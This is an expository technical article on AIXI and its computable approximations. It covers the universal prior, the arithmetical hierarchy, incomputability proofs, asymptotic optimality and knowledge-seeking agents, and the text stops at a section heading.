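# Computable approximations of AIXI and the effect of replacing the universal prior

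## The AIXI agent and the levels of computability

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns about an unknown environment and acts to maximise expected reward. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining sequential decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, published in 1964. Sequential decision theory describes the best course of action when the probabilities are known, and Solomonoff's theory describes how to predict data when they are not. The name joins "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the agent's beliefs.

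No program can compute AIXI, which Hutter proposed as a definition of the problem of intelligence. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) observed that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, since a machine could search the whole game tree. It would not produce a machine that drives a car or survives in nature, because nobody has stated those problems precisely enough for a search to begin. He proposed AIXI to provide that statement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper bound on the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of machine intelligence, and adds that neither the agent nor the score is computable.

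Incomputability comes in degrees. For some incomputable quantities, a program can produce approximations that converge to the true value, but it cannot determine how close any given approximation is. Other quantities cannot be approximated even in this way. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) determines where AIXI and several relaxed versions of it fall on this scale.

### Actions, percepts and rewards

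In each cycle t, the agent takes an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses a robot as an example. Its actions are motor commands and network packets, its observations are camera and sensor data, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

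The history is the full record of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, including histories that will never happen. An environment assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given a history and an action. In the theory of AIXI, these probabilities may depend on any part of the history, even an action the agent took a million cycles ago. Most work on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) instead assumes that the latest percept contains everything relevant about the past.

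The agent still has only finitely many possible actions and percepts, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent also stands outside its environment and influences it only through its actions. Leike calls this the dualistic model and points out that it fits a program playing chess but not a real machine, whose computer is part of the world.

An agent that runs forever could collect infinite total reward under many policies, leaving no way to rank them by that total. A discount function avoids this by giving the reward of each cycle t a weight γₜ ≥ 0, where the weights have a finite sum. Γₜ is the total weight of all cycles from t onwards. The ε-effective horizon at cycle t is the smallest number of steps k for which Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ ≤ ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, events after those k steps can change the agent's normalized value by at most ε.

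The discount function determines how far ahead the agent must look. Under geometric discounting, γₜ = γᵗ for a constant γ below 1. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the effective horizon is 459 steps, whatever the agent's age. If the weights fall off as 1/t², the horizon for the same ε is about 99t steps, so the agent plans further ahead as it gets older. A finite lifetime m is also a form of discounting, with weight 1 up to cycle m and weight 0 afterwards.

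The value of a policy π after a history h is the discounted reward that the policy can expect from then on, divided by the weight that remains:

V_π(h) = (1/Γₜ) × the expected sum of γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …

The division keeps every value between 0 and 1. The optimal value V∗(h) is the highest value that any policy can reach after h, and an optimal policy is one that reaches it after every history. Such a policy always exists under the restrictions above.

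### Planning when the odds are known

If the agent knows the environment's probabilities, it can find the best action by expectimax, a form of planning that alternates between taking the best action and averaging over what the environment may return. Writing ν for the environment, the optimal value satisfies

V∗(h) = max over a of Σ over e of ν(e | h, a) × [γₜr + Γₜ₊₁V∗(hae)] / Γₜ

where r is the reward contained in the percept e, and hae is the history h extended by one more cycle. The formula refers to itself one cycle later, and unrolling it produces a tree in which layers of choices alternate with layers of chance.

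The order of the maximums and expectations matters. Suppose two cycles remain and their rewards count equally. Pressing the left button gives a reward of 0.6 now and nothing later. Pressing the right button gives nothing now but lights a lamp, which is red or green with equal chance. In the second cycle, the agent then gets a reward of 1 if its action matches the colour and 0 otherwise. A planner that had to fix both actions in advance would value the right button at 0.5 and press the left one. Expectimax values the right button at 1 because it takes the second maximum after the lamp has lit.

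With finitely many actions and percepts, a finite lifetime and rational probabilities, this calculation is finite and therefore computable, but it is impractically slow. Two actions, four percepts and twenty cycles already give 8²⁰ branches, about 10¹⁸. AIXI becomes incomputable only when the agent doesn't know ν and has to replace it with something else.

### The universal prior

Solomonoff's proposal was to let programs stand for hypotheses. Take a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can imitate every other computer. The theory uses a monotone machine, which reads its input bit by bit, writes its output symbol by symbol and cannot erase what it has written, so that it may go on printing forever. Let coin flips supply its input. The universal prior M(x), also known as the Solomonoff prior, is the probability that its output begins with the string x. A program p that is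 |p| bits long turns up by chance with probability 2^(−|p|), which gives

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), with the sum over programs p whose output begins with x.

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) specifies that, strictly, the sum runs over minimal programs, those that no longer print x without their last bit. Otherwise it would count the same coin flips many times.

Short programs dominate the sum. A string of a million ones has a short program, perhaps a hundred bits long, so M gives it a probability of at least 2^(−100). A typical random string of a million bits has no program much shorter than itself, so its probability is near 2^(−1,000,000). A string's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. M formalizes the preference for simple explanations while keeping complicated ones at a lower weight.

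Under M, the probability that the symbol a follows the string x is M(xa)/M(x). If some program generates the data, these predictions quickly become accurate. Let q be the probability that M assigns to the correct symbol at a given step. Hutter shows in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that the sum of (1 − q)² over the entire infinite sequence is at most ½ ln 2 times the length of the shortest program for the sequence. If that program is a hundred bits long, the bound is about 35. A similar bound holds for random data generated by a computable probability distribution.

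The definition depends on the choice of U, since a program that is short for one machine may be long for another. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) therefore refers to a set of Solomonoff priors that differ only by constant factors. A constant factor does little harm to prediction in the long run, but it can matter a great deal for an agent whose early mistakes may be irreversible. Leike constructs universal machines that make AIXI behave badly.

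Some programs print x and then compute forever without printing anything more. They contribute to M(x) but to no continuation of x, so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). This makes M a semimeasure, which is a function that assigns at most 1 to the empty string and whose values for the one-symbol continuations of any x sum to at most its value for x. If that sum always equals the value for x, and the empty string gets exactly 1, the function is a measure, an ordinary probability distribution over infinite sequences. For example, if a semimeasure gives x probability 0.10, x0 probability 0.06 and x1 probability 0.03, the continuations sum to 0.09, which is 0.01 less than the probability of x.

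Researchers often interpret the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends, which for an agent means a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that it is equally natural to interpret it as total ignorance about what comes next. Rescaling the probabilities of the continuations at every step so that they sum to one removes the gap, but a program cannot approximate the rescaled version from below, as it can M.

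### From prediction to action

M predicts a sequence that nobody influences. An agent must predict environments that respond to its actions, so Hutter gave the programs those actions as a second input. The notation ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) denotes the probability that the environment ν produces the percepts e₁…eₜ if the agent takes the actions a₁…aₜ. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, which ν does not predict. The environment must also be chronological, meaning that no percept may depend on a later action.

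Now collect all environments of this form that are lower semicomputable semimeasures. (Lower semicomputable means that a program can approach the probabilities from below.) The universal mixture ξ is their weighted average:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w_ν × ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), with the sum over all such ν.

The weights w_ν are positive and sum to at most 1. The usual choice is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the complexity of the environment ν. An equivalent definition, like that of M, sums 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that print the percepts e₁…eₜ when given the actions a₁…aₜ as a second input. M likewise equals a mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures on sequences, up to a constant factor, as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes for the weights 2^(−K(ν)).

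Semimeasures, which allow the output to stop, are admitted alongside proper probability measures because a program can list all lower semicomputable semimeasures by listing all monotone machines. But no program can pick out from that list the machines that never stop producing output.

The class contains every computable environment, and the guarantees for ξ require only that the true environment be in it. Leike argues that this is a weak assumption because quantum mechanics and general relativity, as currently formulated, are computable, and no evidence points to an incomputable universe. This argument is reasonable, but it does not cover a world that contains other agents as powerful as AIXI.

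AIXI is the policy that maximises value when ξ takes the place of the environment. In other words, it is expectimax over ξ. Hutter's original formula, for an agent with lifetime m, unrolls the tree into a single line:

aₜ = argmax over aₜ of Σ over eₜ … max over a_m of Σ over e_m of (rₜ + … + r_m) × ξ(e₁…e_m ‖ a₁…a_m)

Here "argmax" is the action that attains the maximum. This version counts only histories that reach cycle m, so an environment that gives high rewards but ends before cycle m contributes nothing. The recursive definition of value in the expectimax formula above also counts rewards received before an environment ends. The two definitions agree for a measure but not for ξ.

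As the history grows, Bayes' rule shifts weight toward the environments that gave the actual percepts a high probability. The agent needs no separate rule for exploring. As in the lamp example, an action that reveals the true environment allows better choices further down the tree, and expectimax includes that gain in the action's value. Leike cautions that AIXI explores only when its prior makes exploring look worthwhile, so in general it does not explore completely.

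Two relatives of AIXI help separate the difficulty of planning from the difficulty of learning. AIMU is the same planner when it knows the true environment μ (mu), which must be a measure. AINU is the planner for any given lower semicomputable environment ν (nu), whether or not it is a measure. AIXI is a special case of AINU because ξ is itself a lower semicomputable environment, but not of AIMU, because ξ has missing probability and so is not a measure. None of the three is a unique policy, since the definitions allow either of two actions that have exactly the same value.

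### Computable, and nearly so

A real-valued function is computable if a program can calculate its value to any requested precision and then halt. For example, a program can calculate the balance of a savings account after ten years of compound interest to the nearest cent and then halt, and calculating more decimal places only takes a little longer.

A function is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that rise towards its true value, even if the program cannot determine how close they are. M is lower semicomputable because we can run all programs in parallel, a few steps of each at a time, and add 2^(−|p|) to the estimate of M(x) whenever some program p finishes printing x. Kolmogorov complexity is upper semicomputable, since finding a shorter program can only lower the estimate.

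Suppose the biologists now want to know what fraction of the island's beetle species are red. With each expedition, the counts of red species and of all species can only rise, but their ratio can go up or down. It stops changing once every species has been found, but nobody will know when that has happened. A function is limit computable if a program's successive guesses converge to the right answer with no signal that they have done so. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which a user can interrupt at any moment for a preliminary answer. The predictions of Solomonoff induction are also ratios, M(xa)/M(x), of two quantities that each rise towards their true values. The predictions are therefore limit computable, and Leike proves that they are not lower semicomputable.

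### The arithmetical hierarchy

Logicians use a finer scale for yes-or-no questions, the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks each question by the number of alternating "there exists" and "for all" quantifiers needed to state it. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program p ever stops, provides examples for each of the hierarchy's first levels.

Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can correctly determine, for every program p, whether p halts. If such a program existed, a second program could run it to predict whether the second program itself halts. The second program could then loop forever if the answer is "halts" and halt if the answer is "loops", making either answer wrong.

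If a program p halts, running it and waiting will still confirm this. "Program p halts" means that there exists a number k such that p has stopped by step k. Questions of this form make up the level Σ1. Their negations, such as "p runs forever", have the form "for all k" and make up Π1, where waiting can confirm only a "no". Questions that belong to both levels make up Δ1. They are computable because one can search for a "yes" and a "no" in parallel until one of them is confirmed.

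Adding one more quantifier gives Σ2 ("there exists n such that for all k") and Π2 ("for all n there exists k"), and Δ2 is again their intersection. The same construction gives every higher level.

| Level | Form of the question | Example | What an ordinary program can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | there exists k | Does p halt? | Confirm a "yes" |
| Π1 | for all k | Does p run forever? | Confirm a "no" |
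| Δ2 | both Σ2 and Π2 | Does p halt while q runs forever? | Guess, and change the guess only finitely often |
| Π2 | for all n there exists k | Does p halt on every input? | In general, not even guess its way to a settled answer |
| Δ3 | both Σ3 and Π3 | Does p halt on every input while q fails on at least one? | In general, the same as for Π2 |

The Δ2 example illustrates limit computability for a yes-or-no question. A program first guesses "no", switches to "yes" if p halts, and returns to "no" if q also halts. The guess changes at most twice and ends up right, although an observer may not know whether it will change again. Δ2 is the highest level at which an ordinary program can reach the right answer by revising its guesses. Above that level, a machine needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers halting questions. With one, it can decide every Δ2 question and reach the right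 answer to Δ3 questions by revising its guesses, as an ordinary program does for Δ2.

A real-valued function f is classified in the arithmetical hierarchy by the question "is f(x) greater than q?", where q is a rational number. Computable functions are in Δ1, lower semicomputable functions in Σ1, upper semicomputable functions in Π1 and limit computable functions in Δ2. A policy is classified by the question "does the policy take action a after history h?"

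Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary computation can approach it and it cannot guide practical research. No theorem establishes this requirement, and one may reject it, but it explains why the boundary between Δ2 and the levels above it gets so much attention in this literature.

### Prior, value and action

The question "Is AIXI computable?" combines questions that can have different answers. One is whether a program can compute the prior. No program can compute M, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) traces this to the halting problem. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a chapter on the philosophy of the method, presents M as an attempt to meet two computability demands on a universal predictor. It finds a fundamental conflict between these demands, which Hilary Putnam had already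 pointed out in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. A different prior may well be computable. The main example is speed priors, which lower a program's weight for its running time as well as its length.

When a program approximates ξ from below, its estimates of an action's value may move in either direction, because the agent conditions on its history and the value therefore depends on a ratio of prior probabilities. The value also depends on an infinite future, but discounting lets the agent cut off the tree at the effective horizon and lose at most ε of value.

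A program that can compute the value of every action to any precision may still be unable to choose the best one. If the values of two actions agree to a million decimal places, they may be equal or they may differ in the next place, and no finite amount of checking can show that they are equal. The problem is worse if the values are only limit computable. The program's estimates for two tied actions can then keep overtaking each other, so its choice between them may never settle, even though both estimates converge.

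Since either action would do in a tie, one can relax the goal to ε-optimality. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the optimum after every history h, that is, if V∗(h) − V_π(h) < ε. A policy that starts within ε of the optimum but is far from it in some unlikely later situation does not qualify. An agent that aims only for ε-optimality can stop refining its estimates once each is within ε/2 of the true value and take whichever action looks best, without finding out whether there was a tie.

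## Why no program can compute a universal agent

### Four versions of the universal prior

Researchers use four versions of the universal prior, which differ in how they treat its missing probability. M leaves it missing. The normalised prior, M_norm, rescales M's predictions for the next bit to sum to 1. If M gives x0 probability 0.06 and x1 probability 0.03, M_norm predicts 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. The measure mixture counts only programs that print forever, which removes the cause of the missing probability. It therefore assigns the empty string a value below 1, and dividing the mixture by that value gives the normalised measure mixture.

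Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, placed all four versions in the arithmetical hierarchy. The table gives each version's level and the lower levels it does not belong to. The middle column is for the probability of a string x, and the right-hand column is for the probability of a continuation once x has appeared, which a predictor needs.

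| Version | Plain: probability of a string | Conditional: probability of a continuation |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ1, not Δ1 | Δ2, not Σ1 or Π1 |
| M_norm | Δ2, not Σ1 or Π1 | Δ2, not Σ1 or Π1 |
| Measure mixture | Π2, not Δ2 | Δ3, not Σ2 or Π2 |
| Normalised measure mixture | Δ3, not Σ2 or Π2 | Δ3, not Σ2 or Π2 |

For the two measure mixtures, Leike and Hutter prove the negative entries only for particular universal machines, though they expect these entries to hold for all universal machines.

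M is not computable. Suppose a program did compute it. A second program could then use it to write a sequence one symbol at a time, writing 0 whenever M gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. M gives each symbol in this sequence a probability of at most one half, so it gives the first t symbols together a probability of at most 2^(−t). But the second program is one of the programs that contribute to M. If it is 1,000 bits long, M gives every initial piece of its output a probability of at least 2^(−1000). The probability of the first 1,001 symbols would then have to be both at most 2^(−1001) and at least 2^(−1000), which is impossible.

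The same argument shows that M_norm is not computable, because M_norm is never smaller than M. A program also cannot approach M_norm from one side only. M_norm is a measure, so the probabilities of all strings of a given length sum to one. Rising estimates for every other string of the same length as x would therefore give falling estimates for x, and with bounds from both sides, M_norm would be computable.

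No program can approximate the conditional version of M from below. Leike gives a proof, which he credits to Tom Sterkenburg, that starts by supposing such a program exists. Whenever the probability that the next symbol is 0 is above one half, the program would eventually confirm it. A second program could then search for a continuation of the sequence after which the first program confirms this, write that continuation, and then write a 1. The search always succeeds, because a long enough run of zeros raises the probability of another 0 above one half. Repeating the procedure forever gives a computable sequence in which, infinitely often, the actual symbol had a probability below one half. This contradicts the fact that, on any computable sequence, the probability M gives to the correct next symbol converges to 1.

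The measure mixtures are harder to compute. The measure mixture of x is the limit, as n grows, of the sum of M over all continuations of x that are n symbols long. The sum falls as n grows because programs that stop producing symbols no longer contribute. For the measure mixture to exceed a number q, the sum must exceed q for every n, and for each n a program can confirm this after some number k of steps. This condition therefore has the form "for all n there exists k", which puts it in Π2.

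To show that the measure mixture has no easier form, Leike and Hutter start from a question about a number n, of the form "for all k there exists i", that lies outside Δ2. This means no program can answer it for every n, even if the program may revise its guesses until they settle. For each n, they write a program that prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then works through k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, printing another zero each time it finds a suitable i. It prints forever only if the answer for n is "yes". They then build a universal machine on which this program adds 2^(−n−2) to the measure mixture of its opening string if the answer is "yes", and nothing otherwise. All other programs on this machine come in pairs that print each other's output with zeros and ones exchanged, so together they contribute equally to the opening string and its inverse. The measure mixture of the opening string minus that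 of its inverse is therefore 2^(−n−2) if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". If a program's estimates converged to the measure mixture, they could be used to answer the original question by revising guesses, so no such program exists.

A predictor can therefore approximate M or M_norm in the limit, but not the measure mixtures. Normalising has no drawback here, since the conditional versions of M and M_norm are both limit computable and M_norm predicts as well as M.

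### The environment that defeats a computable AIXI

An incomputable prior does not by itself make the agent incomputable, because the agent might choose the right action without knowing the exact probabilities, as a chess player may see that a move is best without knowing by how much. AIXI's incomputability therefore needs a separate proof, and Leike and Hutter give one that holds for every universal machine.

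Suppose a program computes AIXI's policy π. Then we can define an environment μ whose observation never changes and whose reward is 0 as long as every action so far agrees with π. From the first disagreement onwards, the reward is 1 in every cycle, whatever the agent does. We can compute the next reward by running the program for π on the history so far, so μ is computable. It therefore belongs to the class of environments that ξ averages over, where it has some positive weight w.

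Suppose AIXI acts in μ. It follows π, so it receives reward 0 in every cycle. Let cₜ be the probability under ξ that the first t rewards are all 0, given these actions. As t grows, cₜ never increases, and it stays at or above w because μ alone contributes w, so it converges to a limit c ≥ w. After t zeros, the probability under ξ that all later rewards are 0 is c/cₜ, which tends to 1. Since no reward exceeds 1, the value of continuing with π under ξ is at most 1 − c/cₜ. This value therefore tends to 0 and is below w after some history h.

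Compare this with taking any other action after h. In μ, the other action earns 1 in every cycle from then on, which is a value of 1. By Bayes' rule, the weight of μ has risen from w to w/cₜ, which is at least w. Even if every other environment paid nothing, the deviation would be worth at least w under ξ. So we have

w > value of π after h = optimal value after h ≥ value of deviating after h ≥ w,

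which is impossible. The equality in the middle holds because π is optimal under ξ, and the only assumption left to give up is that a program computes π. An environment that punishes the real AIXI in this way also exists, but it lies outside the class, so ξ gives it no weight.

The theorem also covers agents with a finite lifetime m. A policy for one fixed lifetime is a finite table, which some program can store, so for finite lifetimes the theorem is about a program that accepts any m as input.

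### How much suboptimality would help

Leike and Hutter state the theorem for exactly optimal policies. The following extension to nearly optimal policies is not theirs, but it uses the same construction.

Suppose a computable policy π is ε-optimal under ξ after every history, for some ε < w, and let μ be built from π as before. When π acts in μ, it again receives only zeros, and its value under ξ tends to 0. The optimal value stays at or above w, because an agent can still deviate from π in every cycle. The difference V∗(h) − V_π(h) therefore eventually exceeds ε, which contradicts the assumption that π is ε-optimal.

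This excludes less than it may seem to, because w depends on π. Under the usual weights 2^(−K), each extra bit in the shortest description of μ halves w. That description needs at most the program for π and a fixed number of bits for the rule about rewards. The argument thus excludes short programs. A computable policy that is always within 2^(−1000) of the optimum needs a program of at least 1,000 bits, less the fixed number. For ε = 0.01 the bound is under seven bits even before that deduction, which is no restriction worth mentioning. (For some universal machines, the hardness results in the next section exclude every program even at a fixed ε.)

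However, no computable policy can stay within ε(t) of the optimum in every cycle t if the tolerance ε(t) tends to 0. A program for such a policy would have a fixed positive weight w, and ε(t) would eventually fall below w. The policy can still be limit computable because, as Leike and Hutter point out, ε may shrink at any computable rate without changing the policy's level in the hierarchy.

The condition "after every history" matters because Leike proves that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, and any ε, there is a Bayesian mixture under which the policy's value at the start is within ε of the best possible. The proof constructs the mixture to suit the policy, so the result is more a reason for caution about priors than evidence that the policy is good.

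### Doing well in the long run

All of this measures an agent against its own beliefs. One can also ask how well it eventually does in the environment it is actually in. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two standards. Let hₜ be the history that a policy π has produced by cycle t, and let the true environment determine the values. The policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class if, for every environment in the class,

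V∗(hₜ) − V_π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞.

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over the first n cycles tends to 0 as n grows. An agent that makes a mistake in cycles 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 1,000 mistakes in its first million cycles. Under geometric discounting, it can be weakly optimal because the mistakes become rarer, but it is not strongly optimal if each new mistake loses as much value as the last one.

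Both standards compare the policy with the best that is still possible. An agent that walks into an inescapable trap in its first cycle counts as optimal from then on, since no policy could do better from inside the trap. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as unavoidable when mistakes can be irreversible. An asymptotically optimal agent is therefore not necessarily a good one.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. For any computable policy π, they construct an environment that gives a reward of 1 in each cycle where the action differs from the one π would take, and 0 otherwise. This environment is computable because π is. The best policy receives 1 in every cycle and π receives 0, so the difference in value is always 1, and so is its average over time. The proof doesn't use a prior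 or any theorem about learning, and unlike the result on AIXI, it applies to computable agents of every design.

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem has two further parts, which concern exploration and also hold for incomputable policies. First, if the discount function is computable, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class. Take an environment where "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop choosing "down" for long stretches. A second environment can be identical except that, after that point, a long stretch of "down" leads to a reward of 1 forever. The policy never discovers this. Second, under the discount weights 1/(k(k+1)), not even a weakly optimal policy exists. The effective horizon then grows in proportion to the agent's age, so testing an alternative thoroughly takes a constant fraction of its life.

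Leike stresses that the results on exploration hold only for deterministic policies. An agent that randomises can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring tends to 0, for example by exploring with probability 1/t in cycle t. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces Inq, a randomising agent that is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. The paper proves that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, provided its effective horizon stays bounded.

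A randomised policy must also be incomputable to meet either the strong or the weak standard. Cohen and colleagues note that a simple change to the 2011 argument covers randomised policies. One such change is to have the environment give a reward of 1 only for an action that the policy takes with probability at most about one half. With two actions, such an action always exists. A policy whose probabilities a program can compute then earns at most about one half per cycle, while the best policy earns 1. Since this gap never closes, the policy fails the weak standard as well as the strong one. Lattimore and Hutter had thought it unlikely that a randomised program could meet the weak standard, but left the question open.

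Lattimore and Hutter also find some reassurance in the fact that the environment that defeats a given policy is a single one, about as complex as the policy itself, and the world is not usually built to thwart a particular agent. This is less reassuring when the environment contains other learning agents that may be modelling the first, which they concede could lead to an arms race in complexity. Optimality is also easier to achieve in smaller classes of environments. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) achieve it in every finite class with agents that act on favourable hypotheses until experience refutes them. Inq also becomes computable if the class is finite.

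### Agents that seek knowledge

AIXI itself fails the weak standard. Hutter had conjectured that it would pass, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayesian agent of this kind does. Leike explains the failure with an environment in which one action gives a reward of 1/2 and another leads through a long stretch without reward. Eventually AIXI's current strategy looks good enough, and AIXI permanently stops trying the second action. In an environment that is identical up to that point but later offers a better reward through the second action, AIXI keeps collecting 1/2.

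The remedy is to add exploration that does not depend on expected reward. Orseau's two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent ignore reward altogether. An entropy-seeking agent prefers actions whose outcomes are hard to predict. This works in deterministic environments, but the agent would keep watching a coin-tossing machine forever. An information-seeking agent instead maximises the expected change in its beliefs about which environment it is in, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It stops watching the coins once it is confident that they are fair, because further tosses would barely change its beliefs.

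The version of the prior matters for these agents. Leike and Hutter give an example with two equally likely environments. Action α reveals which environment is real, but with probability 0.9 the environment ends before the agent sees anything. Action β produces the same percept in both environments and ends them with probability 0.5. Without normalisation, the entropy formula gives about 0.43 for α and 0.5 for β, so an entropy-seeking agent picks β, even though it learns nothing from it. Normalising the mixture avoids this, and for a finite horizon both kinds of agent still have ε-optimal versions that are limit computable.

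Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, from his 2013 doctoral thesis, combines AIXI with an information-seeking agent. It uses a threshold εₜ that shrinks towards 0. Whenever it is not already exploring, it calculates how much information the best exploration could yield within the εₜ-effective horizon, Hₜ. If this exceeds εₜ, it explores for Hₜ steps. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would.

BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if Hₜ/(t·εₜ) tends to 0. Roughly, this condition ensures that the fraction of time the agent spends exploring tends to 0. If the total information to gain is finite, the agent can start at most on the order of 1/εₜ explorations by cycle t. Each lasts up to Hₜ steps, so together they take up a fraction of about Hₜ/(t·εₜ) of its time. With geometric discounting at γ = 0.99 and εₜ = 1/√t, the horizon Hₜ is about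 50 ln t steps and the fraction tends to 0. With weights that fall off as 1/t², the horizon grows in proportion to t, and no choice of εₜ meets the condition.

BayesExp uses exactly optimal policies for both exploring and exploiting. Leike and Hutter expect that it isn't limit computable, but they have no proof. Their modified agent uses nearly optimal policies instead. When exploiting, it follows a policy within 2^(−t) of the optimum under ξ, and when exploring, one within εₜ/2 of the most informative. Both errors shrink to zero over time, so Lattimore's proof still applies. The agent is limit computable and weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments.

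This is the best possible result in the arithmetical hierarchy, which has no level for policies between computable and limit computable. A policy in Σ1 or Π1 is already computable. In Σ1, for instance, a program can check all the actions in parallel until it confirms the one that the policy takes. But limit computability is a weak guarantee for a robot, which cannot wait for its guesses to settle before it acts. If it computes for a set time and then acts on its latest guess, it follows a computable policy, and Lattimore and Hutter's environment defeats it.

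### The common pattern

The proofs for M, AIXI and asymptotically optimal agents all use a program for the predictor or agent to construct a sequence or environment that makes it fail by doing the opposite of what would suit it. If a class is rich enough to contain this sequence or environment, a predictor or agent that succeeds on every member must lie outside the class. When the class consists of everything computable, such a predictor or agent must be incomputable. Putnam used the same construction against Carnap, and it also applies to speed priors, with running time in place of computability.

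For smaller classes, the predictor must still lie outside the class it predicts, but it can be computable. For example, a simple program can learn to predict every binary sequence that eventually repeats the same block forever. It lists all combinations of an opening and a repeating block, and predicts according to the first one that fits the data so far. The sequence that always contradicts this program's predictions is computable, but it never settles into a repeating block, because otherwise the program would learn to predict it.

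## How hard optimal and nearly optimal policies are

A program can approximate the universal mixture ξ from below, but an agent also has to use ξ to choose a single action. Choosing an exactly optimal action requires recognising ties, which raises the difficulty by one level of the arithmetical hierarchy. An older definition of value, which counts only histories that never end, adds another level. If the agent may fall slightly short of the optimum and value includes all the reward it receives, neither level is added and AIXI is limit computable. It is still not computable, although a planner given the probabilities of its environment is.

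### From probabilities to values

Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, write the optimal value after a history h as a fraction. The numerator is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards a policy can still collect, with each reward multiplied by the probability under ν of all percepts up to that cycle, including those in h. The denominator is Γₜ times the probability under ν of the percepts in h.

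A program can approach both the numerator and the denominator of the value from below. For the numerator, it cuts off the expectimax tree at some cycle m and uses its current estimates of ν. Because no reward is negative, better estimates or a larger m can only raise the result. The denominator also rises as the estimates improve. The value is therefore limit computable, like the predictions of Solomonoff induction, because it is a ratio of two quantities that can be approximated from below.

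This argument works only if the numerator grows with m, but the entropy that some knowledge-seeking agents maximise can fall as the horizon grows. For discounted knowledge-seeking agents with an infinite horizon, Leike therefore obtains only Δ3 for ε-optimal policies and Δ4 for optimal ones.

The values are easier to compute if the environment is a measure μ. A measure that a program can approximate from below is also computable, by the argument given for M_norm. A program can therefore cut off the tree at the effective horizon and compute the value, if it can compute the remaining weight Γₜ, as it can under geometric discounting. The argument doesn't apply to ξ because its probabilities sum to less than 1 by an unknown amount.

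### What a tie costs

Even when the environment is fully known, there may be no program that always chooses the best action. Consider an environment that tosses a fair coin each cycle, showing a 1 for each head, until the first tail, when it shows a 0. After n ones and a 0, the agent chooses α or β, once. From then on, the environment runs program number n, one step per cycle. If the program halts, the agent receives a reward of 1 in that cycle if it chose α and the output is 0, or if it chose β and the output is 1. All other rewards are 0.

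This environment is a computable measure. Suppose a program follows an optimal policy in it. We can then write a second program that computes which action the policy takes when given the second program's own number, and outputs 1 if that action is α and 0 if it is β. Whichever action the policy picks, it earns nothing and the other action would have earned 1, so the policy isn't optimal. This is a standard construction from computability theory. Leike and Hutter point out that planning is also undecidable in partially observable Markov decision processes, a much smaller class of environments in which a hidden state changes with fixed probabilities.

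A program can still reach an optimal action by revising its choice. It starts with α and switches to β if program n halts with output 1. If program n never halts, the two actions are equally good.

The general theorem uses the same idea. The policy uses a fixed ranking of the actions only to break ties. It takes action a if a's value is strictly greater than that of every action ranked above it and at least as great as that of every action ranked below it. If the value function is in Δn, the strict comparisons are in Σn and the others are in Πn, so the whole condition is in Δn+1. AIMU is therefore in Δ2, and AINU, of which AIXI is a special case, is in Δ3.

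Leike and Hutter also prove a lower bound. For some environment ν, AINU is Π2-hard, which means that a program can translate any Π2 question into a question about which action AINU takes. Suppose the question is about a number n and has the form "for all i there exists k". The environment specifies n by coin tosses, as above, and is a mixture of components numbered by i. In every component, β earns 1 in each cycle from then on. In component i, α earns the same if a suitable k exists for that i, and otherwise the environment ends after α. The two actions therefore tie exactly when a suitable k exists for every i, so if ties go to α, AINU takes α exactly when the answer to the question is "yes".

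This proof depends on the rule for ties. In the environment it uses, β is never worse than α, so a program that always chooses β is optimal. In a different environment, which is not in the paper, no limit-computable policy is optimal, however it breaks ties. Suppose α earns 1 in every later cycle with probability a, and β with probability b, and otherwise the environment ends. Let n name a program that revises its guess about which action to take here. Both probabilities start at 0. Whenever the current guess is α, we raise b slightly above a, and whenever it is β, we raise a slightly above b, in steps small enough to keep both below 1. If the guesses settle, they settle on the worse action. A program can approach a and b from below, so this environment is in the class.

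### Accepting a small loss

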